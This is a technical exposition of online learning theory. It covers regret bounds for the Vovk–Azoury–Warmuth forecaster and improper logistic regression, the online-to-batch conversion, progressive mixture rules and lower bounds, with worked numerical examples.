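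Y and η cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know how large the outcomes can be. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* introduced this forecaster, and Azoury and Warmuth rederived its guarantee in a different way in 2001, so it is now called the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster.

The formula is almost that of ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus the penalty λ|θ|², except that ridge regression leaves the current input out of A. Orabona describes the new forecaster as ridge regression run with one extra example, the current input with an imagined outcome of 0. This divides ridge regression's prediction by 1 + xₜᵀA₀⁻¹xₜ, where A₀ is the matrix without the current input. With one input variable and A₀ = 10, the divisor is 1.1 for an input of 1 and 11 for an input of 10. The forecaster therefore shrinks predictions more strongly towards 0 when the input is much larger than earlier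 ones. It is also improper, because its prediction is not a linear function of xₜ.

Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem*, state the guarantee in terms of the eigenvalues of Σ xₛxₛᵀ. If every input has length at most 1, it implies that the regret against any θ is at most

λ|θ|² + dY² ln(1 + T/(dλ)).

With d = 10, Y = λ = |θ| = 1 and T = 10,000, this is about 70, or 0.007 per round. The inputs can also be powers of a single variable, which makes the experts polynomials. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the forecaster as a component for predicting systems that evolve over time, with one copy for each output coordinate.

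No learner can lower the leading term dY² ln T. Vovk proved this up to an arbitrarily small reduction in d, and Gaillard and colleagues sharpened the result with a statistical argument. Estimating d parameters from t examples leaves a squared error of at least order d/t, and adding these errors over T rounds gives d ln T.

Ridge regression has no such guarantee. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1 and each input is far larger than the one before. Ridge regression, with its predictions cut off at −1 and 1, then repeats the previous outcome in every round and loses 4 each time. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster predicts almost 0 and loses about 1 per round, which is close to the best expert's loss. Kakade and Ng found a sequence with inputs of length at most 1 on which ridge regression, without the cut-off, also falls behind the best expert by an amount proportional to T.

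The forecaster's guarantee weakens when the best θ has a very large norm or when the inputs vary greatly in scale. Gaillard and colleagues removed both problems for a learner that knows all the inputs in advance, proving a regret bound of dY² ln(1 + T/d) + dY² against every θ. They left open whether a learner that sees the inputs one at a time could match it. Qian and colleagues later constructed a case in which the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster's regret is proportional to T. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) replaces the limit on input size with a smoothness assumption and obtains a high-probability regret bound of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, for the forecaster with λ = 0.

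### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a label y that is either 1 or −1. Expert θ computes a score z = θ·x and gives label 1 the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Its logarithmic loss on label y is ln(1 + exp(−yz)). Let the inputs x have length at most 1, and let the experts be all θ of length at most B. A larger B allows more confident forecasts, and at B = 10 an expert can give a label a probability of 0.99995.

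In this literature, a proper learner commits to a single θ before it sees the input. As a function of the score z, the loss when y = 1 is η-exp-concave only where η ≤ exp(z), and z can be as low as −B, so the exp-concavity constant for the whole range is exp(−B). Online Newton Step, a proper method, uses this curvature and has regret of order d exp(B) ln T. Online gradient descent ignores the curvature and has regret of order B√T. For d = B = 10 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the regret is about 2 million for Online Newton Step and 1,000 for online gradient descent, so the Online Newton Step bound is useless here despite its better dependence on T.

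In *Logistic Regression: Tight Bounds for Stochastic and Online Optimization*, Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) proved that proper learners cannot avoid this problem. When d is at least 2 and T is at most of order exp(B), an opponent can force regret of order √(BT). For B = 20, exp(B) is about 485 million rounds. Their proof uses two data sources that differ slightly in how often two of three possible inputs appear. A θ that does well on one source does badly on the other, so a learner that does well whichever source it faces must in effect identify the source. To get within ε of the best expert's loss per round, the learner needs on the order of B/ε² examples.

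The obstacle disappears if the learner averages probabilities instead of scores. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper*, point out that the logistic loss is mixable with η = 1 whatever the value of B. Each score corresponds to exactly one probability, and mixability does not depend on which of the two is used to express a prediction. Suppose that two experts with equal weight have scores of 0 and 10, and the label is −1. The average score, 5, gives this label a probability of 0.0067, for a loss of 5.01. Averaging the probabilities gives it 0.25, for a loss of 1.39, which is exactly the bound that the Aggregating Algorithm guarantees.

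The mixture's regret follows from the divergence bound. Take a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with standard deviation B in each direction, and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the best θ with standard deviation μ. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so averaging over Q adds at most μ²T/8 to the best expert's total loss. A smaller μ reduces this extra loss but increases the divergence, which contains the term d ln(B/μ). Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, choose the best μ and obtain

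Regret ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + B²T/(4d)) + ½.

In the running example this is about 51. The result is essentially due to Kakade and Ng, who analyzed Bayesian logistic regression a decade before the work on proper learners. Foster and colleagues reached the same order, d ln(BT), with a uniform prior, and proved that the dependence on ln B is unavoidable for most values of B. Qian and colleagues remove this dependence for a learner that knows the set of inputs in advance. Foster and colleagues also claimed a high-probability batch version of their bound, but the [conversion they used](#) was incorrect, as van der Hoeven and colleagues report.

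### What the integral costs to compute

For coin flips, the weights always form a density of the same type as the prior, so the learner only stores the numbers of heads and tails. For linear regression, the weights stay Gaussian, and updating A⁻¹ and b takes on the order of d² operations per round. Gradient descent takes only on the order of d operations, but its comparable guarantee allows a total loss of twice the best expert's.

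For logistic regression the integral has no closed form. One shortcut is to predict with the single θ of highest weight, which requires only convex optimisation. Kakade and Ng's bound for this method, with a sufficiently narrow prior, is four times the best expert's loss plus a logarithmic term. To keep the better guarantee, the learner can draw random values of θ from the current weights and average their probabilities. Foster and colleagues showed that this takes polynomial time, but said it was not practical. Later papers disagree about the running time. For fixed d, it grows like B¹⁸T²⁴ according to Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, and like B¹⁸T³⁷ according to Di Gennaro and colleagues, so 1,000 rounds contribute a factor of at least 10⁷².

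Jézéquel and colleagues avoid sampling with AIOLI, an algorithm that replaces each past loss with a quadratic approximation. Before each prediction, AIOLI also adds the loss of the current input under both possible labels, much as the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster adds an imagined outcome of 0. The resulting algorithm is fast and improper, but its regret is of order dB ln(BT), so the dependence on B is linear instead of logarithmic.

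Di Gennaro and colleagues return to sampling and exploit the Gaussian prior. Foster and colleagues' uniform prior confines θ to a ball, so their sampler has to keep pushing its draws back inside. A Gaussian prior has no boundary, and it makes the logarithm of the weights strongly concave, a shape for which fast samplers exist. In each round the new algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the previous round's draws and move them to the new weights through a series of intermediate distributions, whose number grows in proportion to B. At each stage, a sampler called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm proposes random steps that tend towards higher weight, then accepts or rejects them.
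2. Average σ(θ·xₜ) over many independent draws of θ.
3. Mix the result with a small amount of the forecast ½, so that sampling error cannot produce a probability near zero and an enormous loss.

With suitable settings, the regret stays of order d ln(BT) with high probability over the algorithm's random draws. The table follows their comparison, in which the running times treat d as a constant and omit logarithmic factors. The third column gives the value of each regret formula without its constants.

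| Method | Order of regret | Value at d = B = 10, T = 10,000 | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | B√T | 1,000 | T |
| Online Newton Step | d exp(B) ln T | 2.0 million | T |
| Mixture, uniform prior (Foster and colleagues) | d ln(BT) | 115 | B¹⁸T³⁷ |
| AIOLI | dB ln T | 921 | B²T |
| Mixture, Gaussian prior (Di Gennaro and colleagues) | d ln(BT) | 115 | B³T⁵ |

The new running time is a large improvement but still far from practical. The proof requires about 32T³ ln(T/δ) draws in each round, or roughly 370 billion for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. In their experiments, Di Gennaro and colleagues used a small fixed number of draws, for a total running time of order T². The regret guarantee does not cover this version of the mixture. With tuned parameters, its average loss on 2,000 examples from each of three standard classification data sets was about the same as AIOLI's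 or slightly lower, and both did better than the two proper methods. With parameters set from B as the theory prescribes, AIOLI was better for small B and the mixture for larger B.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also show that a large B does not worsen the exact mixture's regret when some linear rule classifies every example correctly. The best θ is then infinitely long, because scaling it up always reduces the loss, and the general bound grows without limit. Let γ be the margin, the smallest distance from any example to the boundary between the two labels. Once B exceeds a threshold of order ln T/(γ√d), the mixture's total loss is at most (d − 1) ln(2/γ) plus a term of order ln d. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the first term is about 27. As B grows without limit, the forecast comes to depend only on the directions of θ that classify the past examples correctly, and the probability of a label approaches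 the share of those directions that predict it. Sampling from the weights still takes longer as B increases.

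## How does a regret bound become a bound on expected risk?

An online learner can be turned into a batch learner by running it once through a random sample and averaging the predictors it used. The expected excess risk of this average is at most the regret bound divided by the number of rounds, T. Constant regret therefore gives a fast rate of order 1/T, while regret of order √T gives a slow rate of order 1/√T.

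### The proof

Let the sample consist of n independent draws from one distribution. At the start of round t, the learner has seen t − 1 examples. Write hₜ for its predictor at that point, the function that turns any input x into the learner's prediction. After the last round the learner outputs

h̄(x) = (h₁(x) + ... + hₙ(x))/n.

Orabona gives a short proof. The first t − 1 examples determine hₜ, and example t is a new draw that is independent of them. The expected loss of hₜ on example t, given the earlier examples, is therefore its risk:

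E[ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) | first t − 1 examples] = R(hₜ).

In effect, each example tests the learner before the learner trains on it. Averaging over the earlier examples as well, and then adding up the rounds, gives

E[Σ R(hₜ)] = E[Σ ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ)].

The right-hand side is the online learner's expected total loss. Let Reg(n) be its regret bound for n rounds. The bound holds for every sequence, so it holds for this sample. For any member g of the reference class G,

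Σ ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) ≤ Σ ℓ(g(xₜ), yₜ) + Reg(n).

Since g does not depend on the sample, each of its n losses has expected value R(g). Taking expectations and dividing by n therefore gives

E[(1/n) Σ R(hₜ)] ≤ R(g) + Reg(n)/n.

Finally, if the loss is convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality says that the risk of the average predictor h̄ is at most the average of the risks R(hₜ). With g as the member of G with the smallest risk, the result is

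expected excess risk of h̄ ≤ Reg(n)/n.

The proof uses nothing about the learner except its regret bound. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the general regret bound of 118 becomes an expected excess risk of 0.012. The Aggregating Algorithm's bound of 1.39 for the square loss on [0, 1] becomes 0.00014.

### Averaging the predictors or picking one at random

After the last example, the learner has one more predictor, hₙ₊₁, which depends on the whole sample. To include it, we apply the proof to n + 1 rounds, with the extra example drawn from the same distribution. The learner never needs this example, because the expected loss of hₙ₊₁ on it is R(hₙ₊₁). The bound becomes Reg(n + 1)/(n + 1).

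The learner can also output one of the n + 1 predictors, chosen uniformly at random. The expected risk of the chosen predictor is exactly the average of the n + 1 risks, so the proof no longer needs Jensen's inequality or a convex loss. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (Audibert, 2009) states that this expected risk equals the online learner's expected total loss on n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1.

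Random picking works for yes-or-no predictions, which can't be averaged because the result may be neither yes nor no. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses the conversion to build a policy that offers several responses at once. The policy mixes complete sets of responses from different rounds, and its value is the average of the sets' values.

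When the loss is convex, averaging the learner's predictions is at least as good as picking one at random, and often better. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4, and the learner predicted 0.2 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half. Under the square loss, each prediction has a risk of 0.28, so a random pick does too. Their average, 0.4, has a risk of 0.24.

### What each assumption does

The first step of the proof requires independent examples from the same distribution. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides the first outcome and every later outcome copies it. Let G contain the constant predictions 0, ½ and 1. An online learner soon puts nearly all its weight on the constant that matches the sample, and its average loss approaches zero. On a new toss of the coin, however, that constant has an expected square loss of ½, while the prediction ½ has a loss of ¼. The learner's excess risk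 therefore approaches ¼ as the sample grows.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, stress that an online guarantee covers only the sequence that occurred. Applying it to future data requires assuming that the process generating the data stays stable. Full independence is not always necessary, and *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the conversion to some samples with dependent examples.

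The learner must also go through the sample only once. On a second pass, its predictor already depends on the example used to test it. A learner that memorises every label would have no loss on the second pass, even if the labels were coin tosses and its risk had not fallen.

Orabona describes a legitimate way to reuse examples by drawing them from the sample at random, with replacement. The sample then serves as the distribution, so the theorem bounds the average loss on the sample, not the risk. Orabona applies this to a linear classifier with the hinge loss. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the best weight vector has length 3, then after 10,000 draws the classifier's expected average loss on the sample is within 0.05 of the minimum.

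The comparator g must not depend on the sample either. Suppose that G contains 100 functions, and that a separate fair coin toss decides whether each function's loss on each of 100 examples is 0 or 1. Every function has a risk of 0.5, but the largest total loss among them is about 62.5. A learner that always follows the first function has an expected total loss of 50, so its regret against the function with the largest loss is about −12.5. Using that function as g would give an upper bound of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 on the learner's risk, which is actually 0.5. The bound fails because it treats the function's average loss on the sample, 0.625, as its risk.

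The member of G with the smallest risk is a safe choice of comparator because it depends only on the distribution. When the regret bound depends on the comparator, as it does in linear regression through the term λ|θ|², another fixed comparator may give a better risk bound. Orabona therefore states the theorem for every fixed comparator. This version also covers classes with no best member, such as logistic regression when a linear rule classifies every example correctly.

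### The progressive mixture rule

Applying the conversion to the exponentially weighted forecaster gives the progressive mixture rule. Each round's predictor is a weighted average of the same N functions, so averaging the predictors is equivalent to averaging their shares. The weight of function i in the final predictor is

(1/(n + 1)) Σ exp(−ηLᵢ(t)) / (exp(−ηL₁(t)) + ... + exp(−ηL_N(t))),

where the outer sum runs from t = 0 to n and Lᵢ(t) is the total loss of function i on the first t examples. The learner can discard the sample once it has these N numbers.

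For the three rain forecasters of the earlier sections, with the five days as the sample and η = ½, the shares start at one third each and end at 0.38 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.37 for C. Averaged over the six predictors, the shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. These averages are more even than the final shares because they include early rounds, when the learner had little data.

If the loss is η-exp-concave, the regret is at most ln N/η for any number of rounds, so the progressive mixture rule satisfies

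expected excess risk ≤ ln N/(η(n + 1)).

For the square loss on [0, 1], with η = ½, this is 2 ln N/(n + 1).

The Aggregating Algorithm allows η = 2 for the same loss. Averaging its predictions over the rounds gives the progressive indirect mixture rule, whose bound is a quarter as large, ln N/(2(n + 1)). *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* (Audibert) defines this rule as the average of any predictors that meet the mixture-loss limits in every round. The ordinary progressive mixture is a special case when the loss is exp-concave at the chosen rate.

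The better constant takes more computation. The substitution function is not linear in the shares, so no fixed list of N weights describes the final predictor. For each new input, the learner must compute all n + 1 predictions and average them. Picking one round at random gives the same bound on expected risk and avoids this work, because the learner needs to keep only that round's shares.

The comparison with empirical risk minimisation uses Audibert's bound for that method, √(2 ln N/n) when losses lie between 0 and 1. For N = 100 and the square loss on [0, 1], the bounds on expected excess risk are:

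| Sample size n | Progressive mixture, η = ½ | Progressive indirect mixture, η = 2 | Empirical risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000002 | 0.003 |

The bound for the progressive mixture is 0.0009 with 10,000 examples, a value that the bound for empirical risk minimisation reaches only with about 11 million. All these figures are averages over samples, and [a progressive mixture can do much worse on a particular sample](#).

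The fast rate depends on the curvature of the loss. For a convex loss without enough curvature, the conversion gives a bound of only √(ln N/(2n)), or 0.015 for N = 100 and n = 10,000. Audibert's 2009 paper shows the transition from fast to slow rates with the losses |y − p|^q, which have constant regret for every q above 1. On an interval of length 1, the paper's learning rates give bounds of 0.0002 at q = 2, 0.0005 at q = 1.5 and 0.0024 at q = 1.1. At q = 1.01 the bound is 0.023, which is worse than the 0.015 bound that requires no curvature. At q = 1, the absolute loss, no learner can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√n without further assumptions.

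The same argument works for infinite classes. With a prior P over G, Audibert bounds the expected risk by the smallest value, over all distributions Q on G, of

(average risk of a member drawn from Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(η(n + 1)).

The regret bounds of the previous section convert in the same way. With ten parameters and 10,000 examples, the bound of 70 for linear regression becomes a bound of 0.007 on the expected excess risk, and the bound of 51 for logistic regression becomes about 0.005.

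Sometimes a fast rate holds even though no suitable regret bound exists. In regression with Gaussian noise the outcomes are unbounded, so no single rate makes the square loss exp-concave for every outcome. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by Mirror Averaging*, require a concavity condition only on average over the distribution. They keep the telescoping argument from the regret proof but take expectations before they use the curvature. This bounds the expected excess risk by ln N/(ηn), where η now depends on the noise. Their rule averages the first n predictors and leaves out hₙ₊₁, so it never uses the last example.

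### Lower bounds, and the cost of picking one function

No learner can improve on the order ln N/n in general. Audibert constructs a class of N functions for which every learner, proper or improper, faces some distribution that makes its expected excess risk at least

(κ/e) × ⌊log₂ N⌋/(n + 1),

as long as ⌊log₂ N⌋ is at most n + 1. Here ⌊log₂ N⌋ is log₂ N rounded down, and κ depends on the loss. For the square loss on [0, 1], κ is ¼, the loss from predicting ½ when the outcome is 0 or 1. With N = 100 and n = 10,000 the lower bound is about 0.00006, roughly a quarter of what the indirect rule guarantees.

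This lower bound on expected risk needs its own proof, because the lower bounds for online learning don't imply it. The conversion shows that small regret leads to small expected risk, so if small expected risk is impossible, small regret is too. The reverse doesn't follow, since a batch learner might do well without using an online method.

A learner that must output one of the N functions faces a much higher limit. For a suitable class, Audibert proves that any such learner has an expected excess risk of at least

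(1/8) × √(⌊log₂ N⌋/n)

on some distribution, for the square loss on [0, 1] and n large enough. With N = 100 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.003, more than three times the progressive mixture's upper bound and 13 times the indirect rule's. The limit applies to empirical risk minimisation, to versions of it that add a penalty, and to cross-validation, which chooses a function by testing the candidates on held-out parts of the sample.

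Two constant functions, 0 and 1, show where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability either 0.505 or 0.495, and the learner doesn't know which. The wrong function has a risk 0.01 higher than the right one. In 10,000 examples, the number of ones has a mean only 50 away from 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. A learner that chooses the function matching the more frequent outcome is therefore wrong about 16% of the time, and its expected excess risk is about 0.0016. No other selection rule does better on both distributions. An improper learner can avoid the choice by predicting ½, which has a risk of 0.25, compared with 0.495 for the better function.

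Selection gets harder as the number of candidate functions grows because each inferior one has a chance of looking good by luck. Juditsky and colleagues construct an example in which one of N candidates has a true advantage of order √(ln N/n). Noise gives the luckiest of the others an apparent advantage of about the same size, so no selection rule can reliably find the best one. They prove that every selection rule has an expected excess risk of order √(ln N/n) under a quadratic loss, while their averaging rule achieves order ln N/n for the same loss.

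### Where the conversion came from

The idea of turning an online guarantee into a risk bound is older than prediction with expert advice. According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a limit on the mistakes of the Perceptron, an early online method for training linear classifiers, to bound its expected risk on a random sample. In *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, Littlestone (1989) proposed a conversion for online learners in general, which tests all the predictors from a run on further examples and outputs the best. Helmbold and Warmuth later showed that picking a predictor from the run at random gives a good expected risk without any test examples.

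Statisticians reached the averaging step separately, while studying how to estimate a probability distribution. Audibert credits Andrew Barron's 1987 work with the idea of averaging a sequence of Bayesian estimators. Barron used logarithmic loss, for which the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the estimate. In the coin example of the previous section, the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture's regret over 10,000 tosses is at most about 5.18, so the average of its forecasts has an expected divergence of at most about 0.0005. Barron's proof used the same cancellation of logarithms as the regret bound.

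Olivier Catoni gave the progressive mixture rule its present form in 1997, and Barron and Yuhong Yang proposed it independently. Catoni also proved the fast rate for regression with the square loss. The indirect version came later, from work on sequential prediction by Vovk and by Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth.

In machine learning, Freund and Schapire's voted perceptron of 1998 combined the successive predictors of a Perceptron by voting or averaging, and Di Gennaro and colleagues mention its strong results in practice. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile then gave conversion results for any online learner with a bounded loss in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, presented at a conference in 2001 and published in full in 2004. For convex losses they average the predictors. For other losses they choose a single predictor by its average loss on the examples that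 came after it, plus a penalty that is larger when fewer examples remain. Unlike Littlestone's method, this selection requires no separate test set. Their bounds hold with high probability, whereas Helmbold and Warmuth's result concerned only the expected risk.

### Weighting the rounds unequally

The learner cannot simply discard the early rounds, because a bound on its total regret does not limit its regret over the later rounds alone. Giving all the predictors equal weight still seems wasteful, since the early ones have seen little data and are usually worse than the later ones.

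One solution is to fix unequal weights in advance and multiply the losses by them. Orabona's version of the theorem does this with positive weights αₜ, then uses the same weights to average the learner's outputs into the final predictor. The expected excess risk is at most the regret on the weighted losses divided by the sum of the αₜ. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) also uses fixed weights, but it evaluates each loss at the running weighted average of the learner's outputs instead of at the latest output. The last point evaluated is then the final average, and with equal weights the guarantee is much the same as before.

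Other methods let the data determine the weights. Dekel (2008), in *From Online to Batch Learning with Cutoff-Averaging*, adapts the conversion to conservative learners, which change their predictor only after a mistake. Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, point out that earlier adaptive weightings can have a higher expected risk than equal weights in difficult cases. Their own method never has a higher expected risk than a uniform random pick, and it has a lower one when the risks vary over the first half of the run. For losses between 0 and 1 and an even sample size n, it works as follows:

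1. Run the online learner through all n examples as usual.
2. Test each predictor from the first half on one example from the second half, matching h₁ with example n/2 + 1, h₂ with the next, and so on. The predictor's score is 1 minus its loss.
3. For each of these predictors, toss a coin that succeeds with probability equal to its score. Pick uniformly among the predictors whose coins succeeded, or among all of them if none did.
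4. Output this pick with probability ½, and otherwise a uniformly random predictor from the second half.

The learner can also calculate the probabilities in step 3 directly and use them as weights. When the first half contains many predictors, the expected weights are roughly proportional to the expected scores. The method then lowers the expected risk by about σ²/(2μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of 1 − R(hₜ) over the first half.

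If the predictors in the first quarter of the run have a risk of 0.5 and all later ones have a risk of 0.3, a uniform random pick has an expected risk of 0.35, and the new weights lower it to about 0.342. The gain is much larger if nine-tenths of the first-half predictors have a risk of 1 and all the others have a risk of 0.3, because the expected risk then falls from 0.615 to about 0.30. The gain depends on the variance, so it almost disappears when the risks are close together. With a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the gain is less than 0.0001.

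The theorem's comparison is with a random pick. For a convex loss, the same bound applies if the learner averages the predictors with the new weights. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this average will beat the equally weighted one, which may already be better than a random pick, as in the rain example above.

The method uses the second half of the sample twice, once to continue the online run and once to score the earlier predictors. Reusing the losses from the run itself would be simpler, but Bhaskara and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no rule based on those losses alone can always match equal weights and sometimes beat them, because each loss affects the predictors that follow it. With two rounds, for example, a rule might give h₁ extra weight whenever its loss is low, but if a low first loss also leads the learner to an even better h₂, the extra weight goes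 to the worse predictor. The second-half examples avoid this problem because no first-half predictor depends on them.

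## What does going through regret cost compared with the best batch rates?

For a finite class of N predictors and a mixable loss, converting a regret bound gives the best possible order of expected excess risk, (ln N)/n, where n is the sample size. For classes with continuous parameters, the converted bound is often larger than the best rate by a factor of ln n. For some large classes it is larger by a power of n, or the conversion gives no useful bound. Regret is harder to control than risk because it includes the losses of the early rounds, when the learner has little data. It also compares the learner with whichever member of the class fits the sequence best in hindsight, and a regret bound must hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

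### The extra logarithm

Suppose the outcomes are independent with variance σ², and the learner predicts the average of the outcomes so far. Under the square loss, the average of t outcomes has an excess risk of σ²/t over the best constant prediction. Over n rounds, these excess risks add up to about σ² ln n, so the conversion gives a bound of about σ² ln n/n. The average of all n outcomes has an excess risk of σ²/n. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the bound is about 0.00024, while the excess risk of the final average is about 0.000025.

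The square loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive constant. Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale proved in 2011 that, for strongly convex losses in general, every online learner has an expected regret of at least order ln T on some source of random data, so dividing regret by the number of rounds cannot give a better rate than ln n/n. They also gave an algorithm with an excess risk of order 1/n. It runs gradient descent in stages, doubling the length and halving the step size from one stage to the next, and starts each stage from the average of the points in the previous one.

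In the coin example, the logarithm comes from the proof, which bounds the averaged predictor's risk by the average of the individual predictors' risks. The averaged predictor's true excess risk is only about 2σ²/n. Averaging only the predictors from the second half of the rounds removes the logarithm from the bound too, because their excess risks average about 1.39σ²/n.

A bound on total regret does not limit regret over the later rounds alone, so this method needs a separate proof for each problem. van der Hoeven and colleagues give one for estimating an unknown distribution on d points under logarithmic loss. Converting the regret of a standard online algorithm gives at best order d ln n/n. Their method reaches order d/n as follows:

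1. Start from the prior behind the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, extended to d outcomes, and update it on the first half of the sample, counting each observation at half strength.
2. Use the result as the prior for exponential weights on the second half, with a modified loss.
3. Average the forecasts from the second half and mix in a small amount of the uniform distribution, so that no outcome has a probability near zero.

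The first half of the sample therefore still contributes to the estimate. In the earlier analysis of infinite classes, regret grew with ln T because the good experts occupy a region only about 1/√T wide, and a spread-out prior gives that region little weight. After n/2 observations, the weights have concentrated on a region of about that width, so the divergence term is of order d instead of d ln n.

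For n > 4d, the resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and is

(22d + 28 ln n ln(1/δ))/n.

A logarithm of n remains but no longer multiplies d. However, the constants are large. Ordinary conversion gives an expected excess risk of roughly (d/2) ln n/n, and 22d is smaller than (d/2) ln n only when n exceeds about 10¹⁹.

If a bound on the expected risk is enough, the learner can keep its last forecast. After n observations, Laplace's rule for d outcomes gives outcome i the probability (kᵢ + 1)/(n + d), where kᵢ is the number of times it has occurred. If pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i, the expected value of 1/(kᵢ + 1) is at most 1/((n + 1)pᵢ). Jensen's inequality then bounds the expected excess risk by (d − 1)/(n + 1). For 10,000 coin tosses this bound is 0.0001, whereas converting the same rule's worst-case regret of 9.21 gives 0.0009.

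### Regression with known inputs

In regression, part of the difficulty of the online problem is that the learner doesn't know which inputs are coming. A batch learner has all n training inputs from the start, and it also knows the new input when it has to predict. Qian and colleagues use this to convert regret bounds for the transductive online setting, in which the learner knows the set of inputs beforehand but not the outcomes. To predict the outcome for a new input, the batch learner does the following:

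1. Pool the n training inputs with the new one, and choose a prior that depends on this pool but not on its order.
2. For each t from 0 to n, run the online learner on the first t labelled examples and have it predict the outcome for the new input.
3. Average the n + 1 predictions.

After t labelled examples, the new example and example t + 1 are interchangeable, because both come from the same distribution, both inputs are in the pool, and the learner has seen neither outcome. The expected loss is therefore the same on both, and the rest of the conversion proof still holds. A practical drawback is that the pool changes with every new input, so the learner has to repeat the calculation for each prediction.

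For linear regression, a suitable prior penalises the squared predictions (θ·x)² summed over the pool, instead of the squared length of θ. Measuring an input in different units then makes no difference, because the coefficients change in the opposite direction and the predictions stay the same. If outcomes lie between −Y and Y, the expected excess risk is at most

Y²(1 + d ln(n + 2))/(n + 1).

This bound requires no assumption about the inputs or the size of the best θ. With d = 10, Y = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.0093. The best batch methods have bounds of order dY²/n, so the conversion's bound is larger by a factor of ln n. Qian and colleagues name two such methods: an estimator that Forster and Warmuth proposed in 2002, and least squares with its predictions clipped to a fixed range.

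Logistic regression needs a further step because the best θ may be infinitely long. Predicting ½ every time gives a total loss of T ln 2, so a θ that does at least as well overall cannot lose more than that on any one example. It therefore cannot misclassify an example whose score θ·x exceeds T in absolute value. Qian and colleagues use this fact to build their experts. Each expert picks a direction and predicts with certainty outside the slab of inputs with scores between −T and T. Inside the slab, it uses a Bayesian mixture of logistic predictors, with a prior fitted to the inputs there.

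The known inputs allow at most (eT/d)⁴ᵈ different experts of this kind, where e is about 2.718, so competing with the best of them adds at most 4d ln(eT/d) to the regret. The mixture inside the slab adds about 2d ln T. After conversion, the expected excess risk is at most

6d ln(e(n + 1))/(n + 1)

for every distribution of inputs and labels. A learner that does not know the inputs in advance cannot have a comparable regret bound, since without a limit on the length of θ an opponent can force regret proportional to T.

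With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.061, while the earlier bound for θ of length at most B = 10 was about 0.005. With these constants, the earlier bound is larger only when B exceeds about 10²⁵, so this bound is mainly useful when no finite B is adequate.

The method is also slow: in the worst case, its running time grows like a power of T, with an exponent that increases with d. Qian and colleagues give a polynomial-time version for labels that follow a logistic model and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. It combines only two experts, a Bayesian mixture and a linear classifier trained on a separate sample of the same size. Its excess risk is of order (d + ln n) ln n/n.

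### Rough functions

Larger gaps appear when the class contains very irregular functions. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2026) studies outcomes of the form f(x) plus noise, where x has d coordinates and f belongs to a Besov space. Roughly, such a space contains the functions with s derivatives, where s need not be a whole number and a function may be less smooth in some places than in others. The best batch methods have an excess risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The best possible average regret has the same order if s is at least d/2, but shrinks more slowly, at order T^(−s/d), if s is below d/2.

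The table takes s = 1 and omits constants. Its last two columns give the number of examples at which each rate reaches an excess risk of 0.1.

| d | Rate from regret | Batch rate | Examples, from regret | Examples, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/3) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | n^(−1/6) | 10 billion | 1 million |

The gap arises because the best function in hindsight can fit the noise. Suppose that the outcomes are fair coin tosses with values −1 and 1, and that the inputs are spread evenly over k cells. A function of smoothness s can have a bump of height about k^(−s/d) in every cell, pointing up or down as needed. Each cell contains T/k outcomes, and by chance one value usually leads the other by about √(T/k). If every bump points towards the more frequent value in its cell, the function gains about

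k^(−s/d) × √(k/T)

per round over the constant prediction 0. For s below d/2 this gain increases with k, so the best choice is one cell per example, which gives a gain of T^(−s/d). No learner can predict the tosses, so its average regret is at least of this order.

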